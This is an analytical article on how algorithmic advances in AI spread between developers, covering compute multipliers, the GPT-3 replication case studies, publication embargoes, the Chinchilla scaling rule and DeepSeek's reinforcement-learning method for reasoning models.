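# Disclosure of algorithmic progress and estimates of how fast AI capabilities spread

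## What algorithmic progress is and how it passes between developers

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is any improvement that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can reduce it by improving the network design, the selection of training text, or the way they shape the model after the main training run. They publish some of these improvements and keep others to themselves.

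How long an improvement stays with the company that found it affects how durable that company's lead in AI is and how soon its capabilities become widespread. Outsiders see mainly the improvements that someone chose to publish, and must infer from them how fast all improvements spread. Gundlach notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most of the data on algorithmic progress comes from analysing papers. Companies have the least reason to publish improvements that rivals would struggle to find on their own, so the published ones may well be those that would have spread quickly anyway. An estimate based on them would then overstate how fast unpublished improvements spread, though it could be roughly right if those get out by other routes at a similar pace.

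### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

The compute multiplier of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a 2x multiplier that cuts the training cost of reaching a certain score on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million. He puts most of the multipliers that leading companies find at about 1.2x, some at 2x, and a rare few at 10x.

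Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier. Suppose two developers each have a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them finds a method with a multiplier of 2. Its effective compute is now 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can train a model as good as one trained with the old method on twice the budget. The rival has to double its training compute to keep up. If the rival learns the method, the gap closes without either developer needing more chips.

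In practice, separate gains do not always multiply, and some multipliers change with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x over the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, but the measured total was 7.9x. They also found that some multipliers grow with the size of the training run, so they define the multiplier as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) of compute matches the old method on C. For most of the changes they tested, f was flat. For the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, it rose from 7.9x at an easy performance threshold to 29x at a harder one. The experiments were tiny by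 industrial standards, and the larger figures the paper derives from them rest on long extrapolation.

Another way to get at the total is statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to some 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a known scaling law, which predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

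L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E, A, B, α and β are constants. They then replaced N and D with the "effective" quantities N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)), which grow with the calendar date Y, where Y₀ is a reference year. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if nobody trains a bigger model. In their fit, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had used a similar method and found a halving time of about nine months for image classifiers.

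That formula assigns the same efficiency to any two models of the same size that were trained on the same amount of text and released on the same day, whoever made them. It in effect assumes that every improvement reaches every developer at once. One of the paper's authors now calls that assumption clearly false in an essay on AI software progress from the research organisation Epoch AI. The essay cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the resulting bias could be large in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's figure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, openly makes the same simplification and warns that withheld innovations could slow the catching up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate the shared part of progress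 from the part that belongs to one developer.

### Architecture, data and post-training

Architectural gains come from changes to the network design, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training), the initialization, or the training schedule. A typical example is rotary position embeddings, which encode where each word stands in a text. They replaced an earlier scheme in which the model learned a separate marker for every position.

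A data gain comes from collecting, filtering, mixing or generating training data. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares two public collections of web text. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

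Post-training methods change a model after its main training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This category overlaps with data, because much recent post-training consists of setting the model tasks and rewarding correct solutions. The training rule is an algorithm, but it does little without the tasks, which are data that someone has to build.

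In most estimates, "algorithmic progress" covers nearly all of this, because it means whatever gains remain after accounting for compute. Ho and colleagues include better data but exclude post-training. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the label misrepresents where the gains come from, and would split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. His best example compares two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to larger and better-targeted training data. He acknowledges that he is arguing from experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements. From a later small-scale experiment, Dwarkesh also attributes the larger share of pretraining gains to data. The Epoch AI essay has switched to the term "software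 progress" because it considers "algorithmic" probably a misnomer.

Published evidence is thin on two important sources of algorithmic progress, data selection and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues left improvements in data selection out of their totals because they judged the estimates in the literature (a gain of 3x at most) too uncertain to use. Epoch AI finds too little public information about how much compute developers use for post-training to fit a trend. An overall measure of algorithmic progress therefore combines several kinds of improvement, and outside observers know least about those that developers seldom describe.

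### The routes from one developer to another

Leakage here means the passing of one developer's advance to another by any route, lawful or not. Disclosure is the narrower case in which a developer deliberately releases enough detail for outsiders to use the improvement. Papers, released weights, published code, datasets and technical posts are all forms of disclosure. Weights are a model's trained parameters. A developer who posts them for download normally has to supply the network design too, because nobody could run the model without it, but can withhold the training data.

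The remaining routes do not need the developer's consent:

- Observation of a product. A release proves that something can be done, and sometimes hints at how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens this to the four-minute mile, and cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.
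- Staff moves. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that an algorithmic secret often amounts to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next.
- Theft. Toner mentions a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI that exposed information about how the company develops its technology, and a 2026 breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, in which the intruders took four terabytes.
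- Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Toner relays Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions of this kind. She doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely.
- Independent rediscovery. Strictly, nothing passes between the developers here, but the first one's lead ends all the same.

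An outsider who finds the same method at two companies a year apart usually can't tell which of these happened. The outsider can sometimes measure the lag between when one developer has an improvement or capability and when another does, but the result depends on which event the lag is measured from. The seven months for AlphaFold 2 are counted from its release. DeepMind had the system before then, so the lag from first possession was longer. Conversely, the gap between two finished models can overstate how long the idea took to spread. Even a follower who understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run before it had a model to show, and Epoch AI estimates that this would take perhaps three months.

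### RAND's definition and its six properties

The most systematic attempt to say what leaks comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and "design know-how" that make an AI system appreciably better, for example in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. These include training methods, post-training methods, ways of running a finished model more cheaply or getting better output from it, and strategies for cleaning or curating data. The definition excludes raw datasets and model weights.

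RAND's definition of an insight covers different improvements than effective compute does. It includes a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run, which leaves training compute unchanged, and excludes well-chosen training text, which raises effective compute.

RAND describes insights by six properties. Four affect how hard an insight is to protect: its complexity and size, how many people need access to it, the medium it is stored in, and how much of it an outsider can observe. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect its value to others. RAND does not score individual insights. The entries below for two examples, the Transformer's attention mechanism and a pipeline that filters web text with a classifier, are therefore inferences from how each one works.

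| Property | Attention mechanism | Filtering pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences or equations | One sentence for the idea; a large body of code, settings and test results for the working version |
| Access | Most people who train or run the model | Can stay within a data team, while others use only the output |
| Medium | Code, documents, memory, and the design supplied with any released weights | Code, documents, memory and the filtered text itself |
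| Observability | Partly inferable from a model's speed and outputs | Hard to see from outside, except through what the model is good at |
| Transferability | High across tasks and kinds of data | High across network designs; lower where the target tasks differ |
| Shelf life | In general use since 2017 | Shorter if the target tasks change and the filter needs rebuilding |

Dwarkesh's experiment gives some support to the entry on transferability. Adding a separate effect for the model recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so a better dataset generally helped regardless of the recipe used with it. The experiment used one small compute budget.

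The two examples differ most in how much information they involve. RAND's illustration of a compact insight is the attention mechanism, which workshop participants thought could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. "Train a classifier to pick the useful pages" is no longer than that and would leak just as easily. But a rival who hears it still has to find out which pages are useful and for what, and then process the text. Toner similarly contrasts secrets of a few sentences with datasets of several trillion words. On this reasoning, the idea behind a data improvement spreads about as fast as an architectural idea, but the improvement itself spreads more slowly because much of it comes from the pipeline and the finished dataset.

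In another essay, Dwarkesh argues the opposite, taking the speed with which laggards catch up as a sign that data drives most of the progress. Developers can distil data from any model they can query through a public interface, whereas settings, training tricks and small architectural refinements don't show up in a model's answers. He is right about that difference, but fast catch-up doesn't show how the progress spread, and departing employees can remember training tricks. Distillation may also yield too little data to help much with pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the Chinese firms in Anthropic's report, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's models, which is plenty for post-training but a small fraction of a pretraining dataset of the size Toner describes. Distillation probably spreads some data gains quickly, mainly those in post-training, but does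 much less to spread improvements in the selection of pretraining text.

The value of a leaked improvement also depends on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is of little use to somebody without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the multiplier from the Transformer grew with compute, so a small developer who copied it would have gained less than a large one. Dwarkesh suspects that careful data filtering instead helps small models most, since large ones have capacity to spare for mediocre text. If both are right, a follower with little compute gains more, relative to the leader, from a leaked filter than from a leaked network design.

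## GPT-3 and its replicas, and what was published afterwards

OpenAI published most of the recipe for GPT-3, which makes the model a good case for studying how much a recipe helps followers. GPT-3, described in a May 2020 paper, was a language model with 175 billion parameters that took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, 2022), a series of case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced what other developers did next. It recorded what each developer released and estimated how much each kind of release helped the next developer.

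### Nine models and what their developers released

Cottier's companion post, *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (2022), defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense network (one that uses all its parameters on every input) trained to predict text using at least 10²³ FLOP and roughly the amount of data implied by the scaling laws. He searched for such models by filtering a public database of machine-learning systems, asking a co-founder of EleutherAI, an independent research collective, about attempts to copy GPT-3, and checking a list of large Chinese models compiled by two other researchers. Of the nine models he studied in detail, seven met the definition, including GPT-3 itself, DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B. The other two, the Chinese PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were weaker, and he included them because they appeared to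 be failed attempts at the same goal.

For each model, he recorded separately how fully the developer had disclosed the algorithmic details, the hyperparameter values (settings such as the learning rate), the training code, the dataset and the trained weights. For example, Meta drew on public datasets for OPT-175B but never released the final mixture, so he did not count that dataset as fully released. His estimates of what each kind of disclosure was worth are best guesses with 90% ranges.

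| Item | Disclosure among the nine models | Estimated effect on followers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training process, hyperparameters | Published in all nine cases | Hyperparameter values alone save 8% of the compute for a replication (1% to 20%) |
| Training code | Withheld in five cases | Lack of it delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (one to six) and OPT-175B by two weeks (one to six) |
| Training data | Released in full only for GPT-NeoX-20B | Lack of data and processing code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks (one to ten) |
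| Weights | Among the seven GPT-3-like models, none available outside the developer until OPT-175B in May 2022, and then on request | Little help in building new models; some help in finding uses for existing ones |

The top row comes from Rethink Priorities' summary of the study. In the fuller discussion, Cottier is slightly more cautious and writes that developers "almost always" publish these details.

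The pattern is clear, but Cottier's method of choosing models probably exaggerates it. In May 2021, the South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperClova, a 204-billion-parameter model. Cottier thought it might be as powerful as GPT-3 but left it out of the case studies because he could find little about it beyond a press release. Developers had to disclose a fair amount to be included, so the sample can't show how common it was to disclose almost nothing. Cottier also warns in the study's database that it is incomplete and doesn't always use the most reliable sources.

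He guesses that top researchers prefer to work where others can check and admire their results, and that companies publish their methods in detail partly to attract them. A paper that includes the settings is enough to attract them, even if the company keeps the code and data. Commercial interest can also favour one release over another. Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model, which encourages people to train on Nvidia chips, but kept the trained weights, which would have let some of them skip training.

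### What a published hyperparameter saves

Developers fix hyperparameters before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. Setting it too high can make training unstable and waste the run, while setting it too low wastes compute because the model improves slowly. No formula gives the best value in advance, and the best value changes with the size of the model, so developers train many smaller models with different settings and extrapolate to the large one. They may also have to try a few values over a substantial part of a full-length run. A follower who can read the leader's final values can avoid much of the compute this search requires.

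Cottier puts the cost of the search at 16% of a project's total compute. He started from his own guess of 35% and a figure of about 10% from a researcher at an industry laboratory, and gave the researcher three times as much weight:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 16%

He then halved the result, because a follower without GPT-3's values could still have started from the less suitable values published for similar models. That leaves a saving of 8%, or about $440,000 for a copy of GPT-3.

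A project that would have needed 100 units of compute now needs 92, a multiplier of 100/92, or about 1.09. That is less than the 1.2x that Amodei gives for most of the improvements leading companies find. The saving also comes mainly from the experiments before the final run. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the size and training text of finished models, so savings in those experiments would not show up in their estimate.

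A follower with little money benefits in a different way. EleutherAI lacked the compute to search for good settings at the scale of 20 billion parameters, so it based its choices on GPT-3's. Without them it would have had to accept worse settings or find more compute. Cottier gives rough estimates of the time this saved, two weeks in one place and a month in another, and both ranges start at zero.

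### Seven months to a better model, 23 to a copy

DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's standard for an equally good model. Other developers had already built comparable models without trying to replicate GPT-3 exactly, and Google had completed PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper.

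These lags are measured from GPT-3's publication. Rethink Priorities' summary estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier. Counted from that point, Gopher took 11 months and OPT-175B took 27. The choice of end point matters even more, because DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, a year after it had the model. Measured between the two papers, the lag is 19 months, but DeepMind had built a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication.

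Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier guesses that GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. If that is right, DeepMind would have reached Gopher's level about a year after May 2020 even if OpenAI had published nothing. The seven-month lag therefore reflects both OpenAI's influence and work DeepMind had already begun.

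### Compute, talent and the knowledge that it works

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, since OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and settings. Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle for most followers, followed by engineering talent. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries for an average project of this kind. EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 and received free computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company, but could not get enough chips for a model of that size.

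Replicating GPT-3 became cheaper over time. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million and that Meta's for its replica cost $1.7 million. Most of the difference came from newer chips. Public software for spreading a training run over many processors also made the engineering easier. Some of the lag between GPT-3 and its replicas was therefore the time it took for a known method to become affordable to more developers.

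Money and skill could partly replace each other. By one estimate, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million for all the computing, including failed attempts. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it, because they could afford to make more mistakes.

DeepMind and Google, two of the leading laboratories, already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's view, they lacked the conviction that a much larger language model would be so useful and improve so predictably. Once GPT-3 had demonstrated both, they built their own. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities accelerated the spread of such models most, ahead of sponsored computing and open-source tools. By contrast, he was 90% confident that training code published a year or more late would speed up the top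 developers' next models by no more than a month, because they already had equivalent code.

This suggests that withholding details while publicizing results does little to slow a developer's strongest rivals. I would not extend this conclusion beyond models like GPT-3, whose main novelty was size.

After OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, developers trying to replicate the model had no major algorithmic insight left to discover. When an improvement lies in the details, a rival who has seen the result still has much more to work out.

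Cottier's finding that data was not a serious bottleneck also concerns matching a model from 2020. He estimated that the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000 to produce, while total compute for such a project cost about 31 times as much. EleutherAI assembled its own public dataset, The Pile, without funding. Beren and Dwarkesh attribute most of the gains since then to better selection and generation of data, and a follower would need more than a large amount of web text to reproduce those gains.

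Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, but he says that many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The ranking of the obstacles seems more reliable than any of the individual figures, because the cost of compute exceeded the others by a wide margin.

### What Cottier expected to happen next

Cottier was 70% confident that the top three language-model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would on average make more closed publication decisions in each following year than in 2022. He expected their wish to protect technical leads and commercial secrets, along with worries about misuse and regulation, to outweigh the benefits of openness. He was 65% confident that Google in particular would openly publish fewer of its best language models.

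The second forecast was about developers who copy closed models and release the copies because they object to the secrecy. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, an open collaboration that released a model called BLOOM in July 2022, had all done this. Cottier expected such releases to continue for at least five years, which from the study's publication in December 2022 runs to December 2027. After those five years, he thought it more than 50% likely that this source of diffusion would shrink substantially, for at least one of two reasons:

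- The front-runners are so far ahead, and have such strong incentives not to publish, that nobody else can spread their capabilities by replicating them.
- Even the developers who keep up, and who had been releasing models on purpose, decide that open publication has become too risky.

So he predicted five years of continued releases and a probable decline afterwards. His prediction of continued releases rested on two further estimates. He gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would want to spread capabilities and would match the best results within a year, although Meta had needed about two years to match GPT-3. He gave an 80% chance that less wealthy groups would remain frustrated enough by their lack of access to create demand for such releases.

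Alibaba's release of Qwen3 fits the first part. Nobody can judge the second part yet, because the five years are not over. The leaders' publication decisions are directly relevant to the 70% forecast, but they meet only half of the first condition for a decline. That condition also requires the leaders to be too far ahead to copy.

### GPT-4 and the embargo at DeepMind

Within months, OpenAI moved toward disclosing less, as predicted. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 included the model's test results but not its architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding these details, and both were on Cottier's list.

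The change was largest for information that developers had previously shared, such as a model's design and settings. OpenAI had published these for GPT-3, though not the full dataset, but a developer who wanted to match GPT-4 had to work them out or learn them another way. Without the number of parameters and the amount of training text, outside researchers can only guess where a model falls on a scaling curve. Estimates of algorithmic progress then rely on models whose developers still publish these numbers, and those models may not be the most efficient.

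OpenAI still told its rivals how capable GPT-4 was. If Cottier is right about GPT-3, that was the most useful information for the few companies with enough compute to respond.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

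The six-month embargo is not long by past standards. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The embargo matters more than the Gopher delay because it applies to a whole class of papers, regardless of whether delaying a particular paper is justified.

By 2026, people writing on the subject largely assumed secrecy, as in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report and Toner's testimony. This is only indirect evidence about what laboratories publish, since neither source gives the rules the leading ones use to decide what to release.

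### How an embargo changes the lag

A fixed embargo sets a minimum delay only for learning a method from the paper itself. If DeepMind holds a paper for six months, other labs could still get the method sooner in other ways, such as by hiring DeepMind's staff or discovering it independently.

Let P be the number of months an improvement would take to reach a rival through an ordinary paper, and O the number by the fastest other route, both counted from when the first developer has the improvement. The lag is the smaller of P and O without an embargo, and the smaller of P + 6 and O with a six-month embargo. The figures below are invented, with P set at three months.

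| Fastest other route (O) | Lag without embargo | Lag with embargo | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 20 months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The embargo therefore adds between zero and six months to the lag. In practice O, the time other routes take, is uncertain. Suppose these routes are equally likely to deliver the improvement in any given month, with an average wait of 12 months. The expected lag is 12 × (1 − e^(−T/12)), where T is the time the paper route takes. That gives about 2.7 months when T is 3 and about 6.3 months when T is 9. Under these assumptions, a six-month embargo delays the average rival by a little under four months.

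The delay would be shortest for methods that a departing researcher can explain in a few sentences. It would be closer to the full six months for something like a data pipeline, if the paper gave details that nobody could easily remember.

An embargo also distorts estimates that measure lag from the date of publication. Suppose DeepMind has a method in January and publishes it in July, and a rival releases a model that uses it in September. The true lag is at most eight months, but measuring from publication gives two. If the rival instead discovers the method independently and publishes it in May, DeepMind will appear to have followed the rival. Longer embargoes can therefore make improvements appear to spread faster even when they spread more slowly. Researchers can correct for this if they know how long the embargo lasted and which papers it covered.

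Tougher vetting of papers is harder to correct for than embargoes, because an embargoed paper eventually appears and gives outsiders a date to work with. If reviewers block a paper, estimates that rely on publications leave out the improvement it describes.

DeepMind's count of its papers cannot show how much is missing. A laboratory that wrote 500 papers in a year and withheld the ten most valuable would still publish 490, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Improvements also differ greatly in value. If gains multiplied cleanly, one of Amodei's rare 10x multipliers would equal between 12 and 13 improvements of 1.2x, so a laboratory could publish a dozen of the small improvements, keep the large one, and withhold more than half of its progress. Checking what developers disclosed about each released model, as Cottier did and as the Foundation Model Transparency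 Index does with a longer list of questions, at least shows which parts of the recipe are missing.

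## Two results held back at first: compute-optimal training and reasoning models

Outsiders usually can't tell when a developer found a result that it keeps to itself. Two results are partial exceptions, because another company later published them. One is a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text. By one account, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it in March 2022. The other is the method for training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI kept the details private when it released its first such model in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a working version of the method four months later.

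### How DeepMind corrected the balance of parameters and text

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters, but most developers still trained on close to the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3.

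In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the rule at DeepMind by training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text. For each budget, the final error fell and then rose as size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. The results implied that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

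They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best when this decline ends about when the text runs out. The OpenAI researchers had used the same schedule length for every run and relied on errors measured partway through. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, so the need for text appeared to grow more slowly with budget than it really does.

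DeepMind then trained a new model, Chinchilla, on about the same budget as its older model Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

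By this approximation, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the budgets as equal, and their fuller count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Either way, Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects at a quarter of Gopher's size. DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the way it split text into tokens and the mix of text, so the better balance between model size and training data may not account for the whole improvement. The 400 smaller runs are better evidence for the rule than this comparison is.

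*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training error only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer an even smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run.

### What the paper gave to other developers

When OpenAI published GPT-3's settings, it helped its followers but also passed on a poor allocation of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters makes sense only with around 4 trillion training tokens and at least 12 times the compute OpenAI used. Many developers of large models had followed the same setup. If OpenAI later found the better balance and kept quiet, rivals relying on its earlier publications would have kept using the worse one.

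The correction fits in a sentence, so it could leak as easily as the compact insights in RAND's report. A follower can apply it with one multiplication, without repeating the hundreds of training runs DeepMind needed to find it. But the follower also needs enough training text. At Gopher's compute budget, the rule calls for more than four times as many tokens as DeepMind had used, which made large text collections more valuable. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on text from the same collection as Gopher's and had not released that collection in full.

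Publication also let outsiders check the work. *Chinchilla scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, re-estimated the formula DeepMind fitted in its third method and found problems with the published values. The corrected formula agreed better with DeepMind's other two methods. A company that keeps such a rule secret gets no outside check and might act on a flawed version for longer.

### Who knew the rule before March 2022

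Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. He gives no date and names no document or person, but he frequently talks to researchers at these companies and reports that some occasionally tell him things that seem like leaks of important secrets. His remark appears to be the only public source for the claim.

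The circumstantial evidence is weak. *Is the scaling race finally on*, an essay from the week after the paper, says that nobody had published a model far larger than GPT-3 and that DeepMind's result makes this easier to understand. A company that knew the rule would have had little reason to build a much larger model, but so would a company short of chips. Microsoft and Nvidia had in fact published a model three times the size of GPT-3.

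Earlier models suggest when each lab discovered the rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it presumably did not know the rule at the time. It published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, 22 months before DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla. If Shlegeris is right, OpenAI's head start on the public was probably less than two years. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 with about one token per parameter, so it probably discovered the rule in the 15 months before it published.

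As with an embargoed paper, ordering the developers by publication date could wrongly place OpenAI and Anthropic behind DeepMind. Even if both companies knew the compute-optimal training rule earlier, they may not have found it independently, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have brought the idea, or the beginnings of it, with them.

### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

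A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers had long gotten models to write one by asking for it in the prompt or by training them on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such method in full. DeepSeek calls the algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and gives attempt i a reward r_i. There is a further reward for using the required format. The algorithm then computes the attempt's "advantage":

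A_i = (r_i − mean of all 16 rewards) / standard deviation of all 16 rewards

Training raises the probability of text with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of text with a negative one. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and all attempts use the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

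The method therefore works best with problems the model solves some of the time, and it needs harder ones as the model improves. A rival who copies the formula still has to collect tens of thousands of suitable problems with reliable answers.

DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. According to the revised version of the paper, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, but they were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand edited examples, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

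### From the first reports to R1

The public first heard of OpenAI's work through a leak in November 2023. Citing two unnamed sources, Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a powerful discovery. Fortune (2023) added that OpenAI had acknowledged a project called Q\* in an internal email, and that the system could reportedly pass basic mathematics tests.

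| Date | Event | Time before R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2023 | News reports describe Q\* | 14 months |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning | 11 months |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and reports results for o1 | 4 months |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, online | 2 months |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3 | 1 month |
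| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper | |

The 2023 reports about Q\* contained almost nothing a rival could use, so outsiders tried to work out the method from its name. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough*, a forum post from the time, relays the guess that the method combined Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, with A\*, a search algorithm. DeepSeek later got its results without using either of them.

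The product release was much more informative. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) named the approach, reinforcement learning on a chain of thought, and reported that accuracy kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning about each problem. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI also printed several of o1-preview's chains of thought in full, so a rival could see what successful training produced, including how the model responded to a mistake by trying another approach.

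OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the reward rules or the training problems. It also hid the raw chains of thought from ordinary users and showed them a summary written by a model. It cited "competitive advantage", user experience and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. API customers could not see the hidden tokens either, and Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that they still had to pay for them.

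R1 was about as good as o1, the model OpenAI had announced in September. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 74.4% for o1 and 44.6% for o1-preview. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

### What DeepSeek published and what others rebuilt

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its algorithm, its rewards and the order of its training stages. It said more in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company clarified details in response to the referees, including the kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek also disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

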